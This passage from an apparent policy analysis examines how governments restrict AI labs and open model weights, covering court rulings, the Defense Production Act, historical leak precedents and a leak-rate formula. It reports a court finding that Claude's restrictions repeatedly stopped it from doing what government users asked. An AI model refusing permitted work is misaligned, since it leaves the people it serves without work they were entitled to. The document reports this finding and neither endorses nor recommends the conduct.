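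On 25 September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Section 4713 of the procurement code, the law at issue, covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, so the Pentagon did not have to treat Anthropic as an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic deliberately builds restrictions into Claude, that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that Anthropic and the Pentagon had argued over its use in a military operation. The Pentagon could therefore doubt whether Claude would work when needed. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions.

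Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws, but their accounts of the motive are hard to reconcile. Lin's has more evidence, much of it in Hegseth's own words. Katsas makes a good point that an army shouldn't depend on a product that may refuse an order. But that is a stronger reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, than to put Anthropic in a category meant for saboteurs. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

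Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with concerns. Lin's March injunction prevented most of this damage. The government pointed out that the company's valuation had risen in the meantime.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Hegseth's other threat was to use the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the president require a company to accept government orders he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before anyone else's. Most of the act lapses unless Congress periodically renews it. The Pentagon could use the act to make an AI lab provide it with computing time or access to an existing model ahead of commercial customers. Executives who wilfully refuse risk up to a year in prison, though the maximum fine is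 only $10,000.

It is less clear that the government could use the act to change what a lab sells. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject an order if it doesn't supply the item or if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that it has never sold Claude for autonomous weapons and that its usage policy is a regular term. The government could answer that it wanted the same model with two sentences removed from the contract. That answer is fairly strong, because Lin found that the Pentagon's usage limits existed only in the contract. It would be much weaker if officials ordered a lab to train a new model without refusals. The rules also let a supplier reject orders for things it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years, which might protect a lab's unreleased models.

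Another part of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden used this power in a 2023 executive order to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A future president could use the same power to find out whether a lab intends to publish its models' weights.

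Stopping the publication would be harder. The act lets the president allocate scarce materials, but he can control how a material is distributed in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence. Anyone can copy a file of weights for almost nothing, so the government could hardly call it scarce. The act also does not let the president seize the company, because Congress let its power to requisition property expire in 1953. A year earlier, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

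### How the cases compare

| Case | Speed | Legal review | Stated reason | Apparent further motive | Damage to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | Four months after the sale | None, as the decision is final | National security | A warning to startups, leverage over Washington | Lost a $2 billion sale |
| Ant Group | Ten days after Ma's speech | None | New lending rules | Disciplining a critic | Lost about three quarters of its value |
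| Didi | Two days after listing | None | Data security | Punishing a listing that officials had opposed | $1.2 billion fine, shares down over 80 percent |
| TikTok | 21 months from law to sale | Supreme Court, before the deadline | Users' data and foreign influence | Trade bargaining and popularity during the delays | ByteDance left with 19.9 percent of the US business |
| Nexperia | Immediate, suspended after seven weeks | Possible, but does not pause the order | Supply of chips | American pressure | A divided company and an owner without control |
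| Anthropic | Three days after the ultimatum | Two courts, opposite results | Risk of sabotage or unreliability | Punishing criticism, according to Lin | Some lost contracts, most of the feared loss avoided so far |

The officials who intervened quickly did not have to justify themselves to a judge first. Skipping that step helps in a real emergency, but also makes it easy to act on a grudge or miss an obvious consequence. The Dutch government might have foreseen that China, where Nexperia had important factories, would retaliate. The American courts were no faster than the officials, but Judge Lin limited the damage to Anthropic within a month.

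States outside China that tried to control technology firms also had to deal with the Chinese government. Beijing used an export rule to influence the sale of TikTok and blocked chip exports to make the Dutch minister back down. An AI lab with staff, chips or investors in two countries could similarly receive contradictory orders from the two governments.

### A lab that wants to publish weights

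A government could most directly stop a lab from publishing its weights if it had power over individual business decisions, as the Dutch minister did. But the Dutch law itself would be a poor fit, because it protects the supply of goods and publishing weights increases that supply. A minister would have to argue that the country was losing the benefit of a technology that its own companies could still use.

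A special management share would work better if the state already held one with a veto that covered the release. The state's director would learn of the planned upload while the weights were still private, and the company would have little basis for objecting to a right it had agreed to. Chinese officials may see little need for such a share in a lab that already responds to their informal requests.

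Regulators could use the measures taken against Ant and Didi as threats. They could hold up a lab's share listing or remove its chatbot from app stores within days, and the threat of either might persuade a lab that needs money or users to keep its weights private. Once the weights were public, the same measures could punish the lab but not undo the release. A forced sale would take too long to stop a release planned for next week, though new owners might decide to keep later models closed. The Manus order is a warning to Chinese founders who hope to publish from Singapore without asking Beijing.

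Exclusion from government business has the least effect on a lab that gives its models away and sells little to the state. The Pentagon's argument would also be weaker, since the Pentagon could keep its own copy of an open model and retrain it to remove unwanted refusals. An American lab with large federal contracts would have more to lose. If officials cut it off for publishing model weights, it could cite Lin's ruling and argue that they were punishing speech, though it would first have to persuade a court that weights are speech. The government could try to avoid that argument by banning open release in its contracts. On Katsas's reasoning, a lab that refused to sign would lose business over a contract term, not its speech.

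## Whether restrictions hold once a model can be copied

A state that stops a company from publishing its model's weights still has to keep them from getting out some other way. Governments have had the same problem with encryption programs, virology papers and nuclear bomb designs. Much of the information got out in all three cases, but nuclear controls still slowed the spread of weapons, because a bomb design is of little use without plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

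### Encryption software

In the early 1990s American export law treated strong encryption software as a weapon. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and people soon sent copies abroad over the internet. The Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for about three years. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

The rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code on paper in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program from them.

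Companies had to be more careful, so Netscape offered Americans a web browser with 128-bit keys and gave most foreigners one with 40-bit keys, which have only about a trillion possible values. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, broke a message from the foreign version in eight days, using about 120 ordinary workstations. Foreign competitors also sold encryption that American companies could not export. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

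In January 2000, with court challenges to the rules still under way, the Clinton administration let companies export retail encryption of any strength after a single review. It also let anyone post open source encryption code if they told the government where it was.

For most of a decade, the export rules kept strong encryption out of the software that most people abroad used, but they never kept it from people who went looking for it. The rules were still doing damage in 2015, when researchers found that many websites accepted the weak export keys and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

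### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The original virus had killed more than half the people known to have caught it. In December an American advisory board recommended, but could not require, that *Science* and *Nature* publish the two papers without the details that would let others repeat the work.

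Officials wanted to give the full methods to researchers who needed them, but never found a workable way to do it. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference, and other scientists had seen the manuscripts. In March 2012 the board read revised versions and reversed its position, voting unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 on Fouchier's.

The Dutch government had a stronger tool in European export rules, which covered technology related to the virus. It decided that Fouchier needed a licence to send his manuscript to *Science* in Washington. He first said he would publish without one, then applied under protest. The government granted the licence in April and the paper came out in June. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds.

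The dispute delayed the papers by several months, but both journals eventually printed the methods. The Dutch licence is still a useful precedent, because a democratic government made a scientist ask permission before publishing and he complied. American officials later tried to act earlier, by refusing funding, which is much easier than containing an experiment's results. From October 2014 to December 2017 they withheld new funding from some experiments that could make flu and similar viruses more dangerous.

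### Bomb designs and plutonium

The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945, before anyone had tested it. The Soviet Union did not explode its own version until August 1949. Besides checking the design, its scientists had to find uranium and build a reactor to turn it into plutonium. The reactor started only in 1948.

In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design in about three years. After India's nuclear test in 1974, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate controls on materials and equipment.

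Secrecy about how to make the materials also mattered. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and they helped Pakistan build its bomb. But Libya bought centrifuge parts and a weapon design from Khan's network and was still far from having a bomb when it gave up its weapons program in 2003. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than could work out a basic design.

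### Which of these weights resemble

Model weights are as easy to copy as PGP, though the files are larger. They are also more useful to an unskilled person than a virology paper, because a downloaded model is ready to use, while a reader of Fouchier's paper still needed a secure laboratory and years of training.

Large models look a little more like bombs because the hardware needed to run them is expensive. Kimi K3 needs eight Nvidia B300 chips to hold it. At an assumed rent of $5 an hour each, they cost $40 an hour, or about $29,000 for a month. That would deter a casual teenage hacker but not a successful ransomware gang.

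AI chips are harder to control than plutonium. Inspectors can account for plutonium by the kilogram, and no company rents it out. Chips can be rented by the hour, sit in data centres around the world, and are used mostly for legitimate work. A state that controls chips can probably stop a hostile army from running thousands of copies of a model, but it can't stop a gang from running a single copy.

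For small users, restrictions on weights will probably work about as well as the old encryption rules did. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily. The encryption rules mostly determined who could get encryption easily. That helps somewhat if a government is worried about casual criminals, but very little if it is worried about spies.

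### Where a state can act after the upload

The government could try to make Hugging Face, an American company, delete a model's files, but this would face the same free speech objections as an order against the developer. Most casual users would probably give up, while others would go to ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba, or share the files directly. In February 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown requests, but people kept sharing copies.

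Automatically blocking copies would not help much. A website can recognise an exact copy of a file by its digital fingerprint, but changing one of the model's trillions of numbers changes the fingerprint. A repository would do more good by taking down versions whose makers advertise that they have removed the safeguards.

Cloud companies are a better target for the largest models, because few people own enough hardware to run them. A cloud company can easily stop offering Kimi K3 as a ready-made service, but it would find it harder to stop a customer from renting bare servers and loading the weights privately, since it doesn't normally inspect what customers run. Requiring cloud companies to check the identity of anyone renting dozens of advanced chips would catch some of these customers, but the rule would have to apply in other countries too.

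Washington has the most experience with restricting chips. Until recently, a Chinese company could avoid the export rules by renting restricted chips in another country. According to CNAS, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim rule on this kind of remote access on 16 November 2026.

But enforcement is slow. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that American officials began investigating the Singapore company Megaspeed in 2024 on suspicion of sending Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed, its related companies and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba to the Entity List until 24 November 2026. In those two years, Chinese developers published several generations of open models.

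### American companies that use Chinese models

Once a model has been copied, a state can still restrict the businesses and government offices that use it. On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress was warned about that equipment in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

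IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) cites the report's findings that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies told investigators that they had never paid a Chinese developer, so spending is a poor measure of how widely American firms use these models.

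DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model in a larger system would take six months. This supports the chairs' warning, though the estimate covers only one model. The comparison with Huawei is weaker in another respect, because Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States. That greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, and Alibaba cannot switch those copies off.

The chairs made 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several, including a national effort to build American open models and an "AI bill of materials", which would show buyers which models a product contains. The chairs would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They did not propose a general ban on private use.

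These measures would reduce American companies' dependence on China and their exposure to any hidden flaws in the models, but they would do almost nothing to stop criminals from using the models. The House report describes attacks on several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, in which the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Requiring American companies such as Airbnb to use a different model would not have prevented those attacks.

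### Procurement bans and the blacklist that did not happen

Congress has gone furthest in restricting the AI that the government buys for its own use. The defence authorisation act for 2026 prohibits the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek or its parent company, High-Flyer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The ban also covers AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea more generally. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) adds that contractors may not use these systems either, though the defence secretary can grant waivers case by case.

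Lawmakers want to extend this. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the Senate's proposed defence bill for 2027 names ten Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba. The bill would also ban "derivative models", which are made largely by fine-tuning, distilling, compressing or merging a banned model. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) explains that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had only got through committee. Another proposal, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop all federal agencies from buying software built on Chinese models.

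Without the rule on derivatives, a contractor could rename Qwen and sell it to the Pentagon. But the rule could reach much further than that. Officials would have to decide, for example, whether Nvidia's Nemotron models, trained partly with DeepSeek's models, count as derivatives. They would often have to rely on the seller's account of how it trained a model.

A test of the model itself might be easier to apply. Just Security proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for testing models from any country. Cloud companies and large customers would adopt them first, and government contracts could later require them, as happened with an earlier standard for protecting sensitive information. Just Security expects current Chinese models to fail such tests. But unlike a ban based on nationality, the tests would give Chinese developers a reason to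 improve their models.

The Trump administration has considered tougher measures against Chinese developers but has so far dropped them. In 2025 a government panel approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded by accusing Washington of abusing export controls. Zhou found that by October 2026 the government had not blacklisted any Chinese open-model company for distilling American models.

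Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes three other ideas that officials abandoned: an official security warning, an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches, and rules under the Commerce Department's powers over technology supply chains. Axios' sources said in July that officials were considering a ban again after the launch of Kimi K3.

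Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List would probably do less than supporters hope. The list restricts what people may send to a company, and an American who downloads a file from DeepSeek sends it nothing of value. Zhipu was already on the list when it published GLM-5.3. The Commerce Department's supply-chain powers are better suited because they cover what Americans buy and use. The department used them in 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. But these powers rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which protects informational materials, and a court might find that this protection covers weights.

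Businesses also object to a ban. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly 200 startups warned in July that a ban would put hundreds of startups out of business and leave the market to Anthropic. They have an interest in cheap models, but American open models were then well behind Chinese ones. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes a milder bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

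The White House's voluntary testing framework explicitly does not restrict open models that have already been released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). OODA Loop's *China’s ‘AI for All’ Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested sanctions on foreign models that copy American ones, and pressure on the companies that use them.

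### How much time a restriction buys

Suppose a government stops a company from publishing a model, and a foreign rival will publish an equally good one in *G* months. Before then, the restricted weights might leak through a thief, a careless partner or an angry employee. Call the leak rate *h* per month and assume it never changes. The chance that the weights are still private after *t* months is then e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. Adding up that chance over the whole period from day one to month *G* gives the expected length of exclusivity, the time before anyone else has an equal model:

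(1 − e^(−hG)) / h

If *G* is 8 and *h* is 0.05 (roughly a 5 percent chance of a leak each month), the answer is about 6.6 months. On average, the government loses about 1.4 months because of the possibility of a leak. The table gives the result, in months, for other values.

| Leak rate per month | Rival publishes in 2 months | In 4 months | In 8 months | In 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 21.3 |
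| 0.05 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 14.0 |
| 0.20 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Good security gains little time when a rival is close behind. Cutting the leak rate from 0.20 to 0.01 gains about ten days if the rival is two months behind, and 16 months if it is two years behind.

A government can also try to persuade the rival to wait. Starting from 6.6 months, halving the leak rate adds about 20 days, while an agreement that delays the rival's release by four months adds almost two and a half months. This is a good argument for talks between Washington and Beijing, if each can check that the other keeps its promise.

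Realistic values of *G* are fairly small. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, trailed by two months in general ability and five in hacking. Mahmood (2026) cited Epoch AI's estimate, in testimony to a House committee, that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. *G* is already zero for an American open model weaker than the best Chinese one.

Nobody has good data on *h*. LLaMA leaked soon after Meta sent the weights to many researchers. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a version of a model that Mistral had not published. A lab that keeps the weights on its own servers should be less likely to have a leak than either company was, but a government that wants hundreds of trusted partners to hold copies should expect a higher leak rate.

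The formula also assumes that the government knows when the rival will publish. If the rival is equally likely to take 2 months or 14, the average is still 8, but expected exclusivity falls from 6.6 months to 6.0. The weights have more time to leak during a longer wait, so the 14-month case adds less exclusivity than the 2-month case takes away.

*G* also depends on what the government and its companies do. A rival that learns by distillation will take longer if it cannot get answers to copy. According to Zhou, Anthropic said in October that new defences had cut the reasoning text distillers could extract from its models by 90 to 99 percent. But a ban might encourage a rival to publish sooner to win over users disappointed by the ban.

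The model also treats every leak as public. A foreign intelligence service that steals the weights will probably keep them to itself. Criminals would then still have to wait for the rival's release, but the government would already have lost its advantage over the country it may fear most.

Most importantly, the formula counts every month as equally valuable. The hospitals in the earlier example needed two months to fix their systems, so they care most about the chance that the weights stay private that long. At a leak rate of 0.05, that chance is about 90 percent, provided that no rival publishes first. Further delay would help the hospitals much less. It would also keep the model from defenders and ordinary users, a harm that the formula leaves out.

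### Dependence and national models

Restrictions also affect countries that make neither the leading closed nor the leading open models. The June 2026 order made hosted American models look less dependable to these countries than Chinese open weights they had already downloaded.

In October Beijing's draft export controls made the supply of new versions less certain. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* sees the draft as a potential shift in China's "longtime embrace" of open-weight models and examines what this could mean for AI sovereignty, a country's control over the AI it relies on. As written, the draft would automatically license open releases, so the shift is still only potential. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke, concludes that Beijing is making clear that it could cut off the supply, but is not doing so.

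Such a change would affect many national AI projects. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which are building language models. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 19 adapt an existing open-weight model, 17 train their own from scratch and 4 do both. More than half of these 40 rely at least partly on somebody else's weights. If new releases stopped, these projects could keep the weights they have but would gradually fall behind.

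Governments wanted their own models before the June order, and that index dates from May. The order gave them another reason. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes AI sovereignty as a once-niche concern that many countries now share. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that if Europe adopted Chinese open models uncritically, it would only replace one dependency with another.

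Training a competitive model from scratch is too expensive for most countries, so a sensible government might keep copies of several open models, test them itself and make sure it can switch between them. That would protect public services from a sudden order from the US or Chinese government, but those services could still fall behind later.

If the larger national projects succeed, they will also make future restrictions harder to enforce. More developers will be able to build strong models and might publish them, and the US and Chinese governments could not stop them with orders to their own companies. Few national models are near the frontier yet, so this will matter more for restrictions in the 2030s than in 2027.
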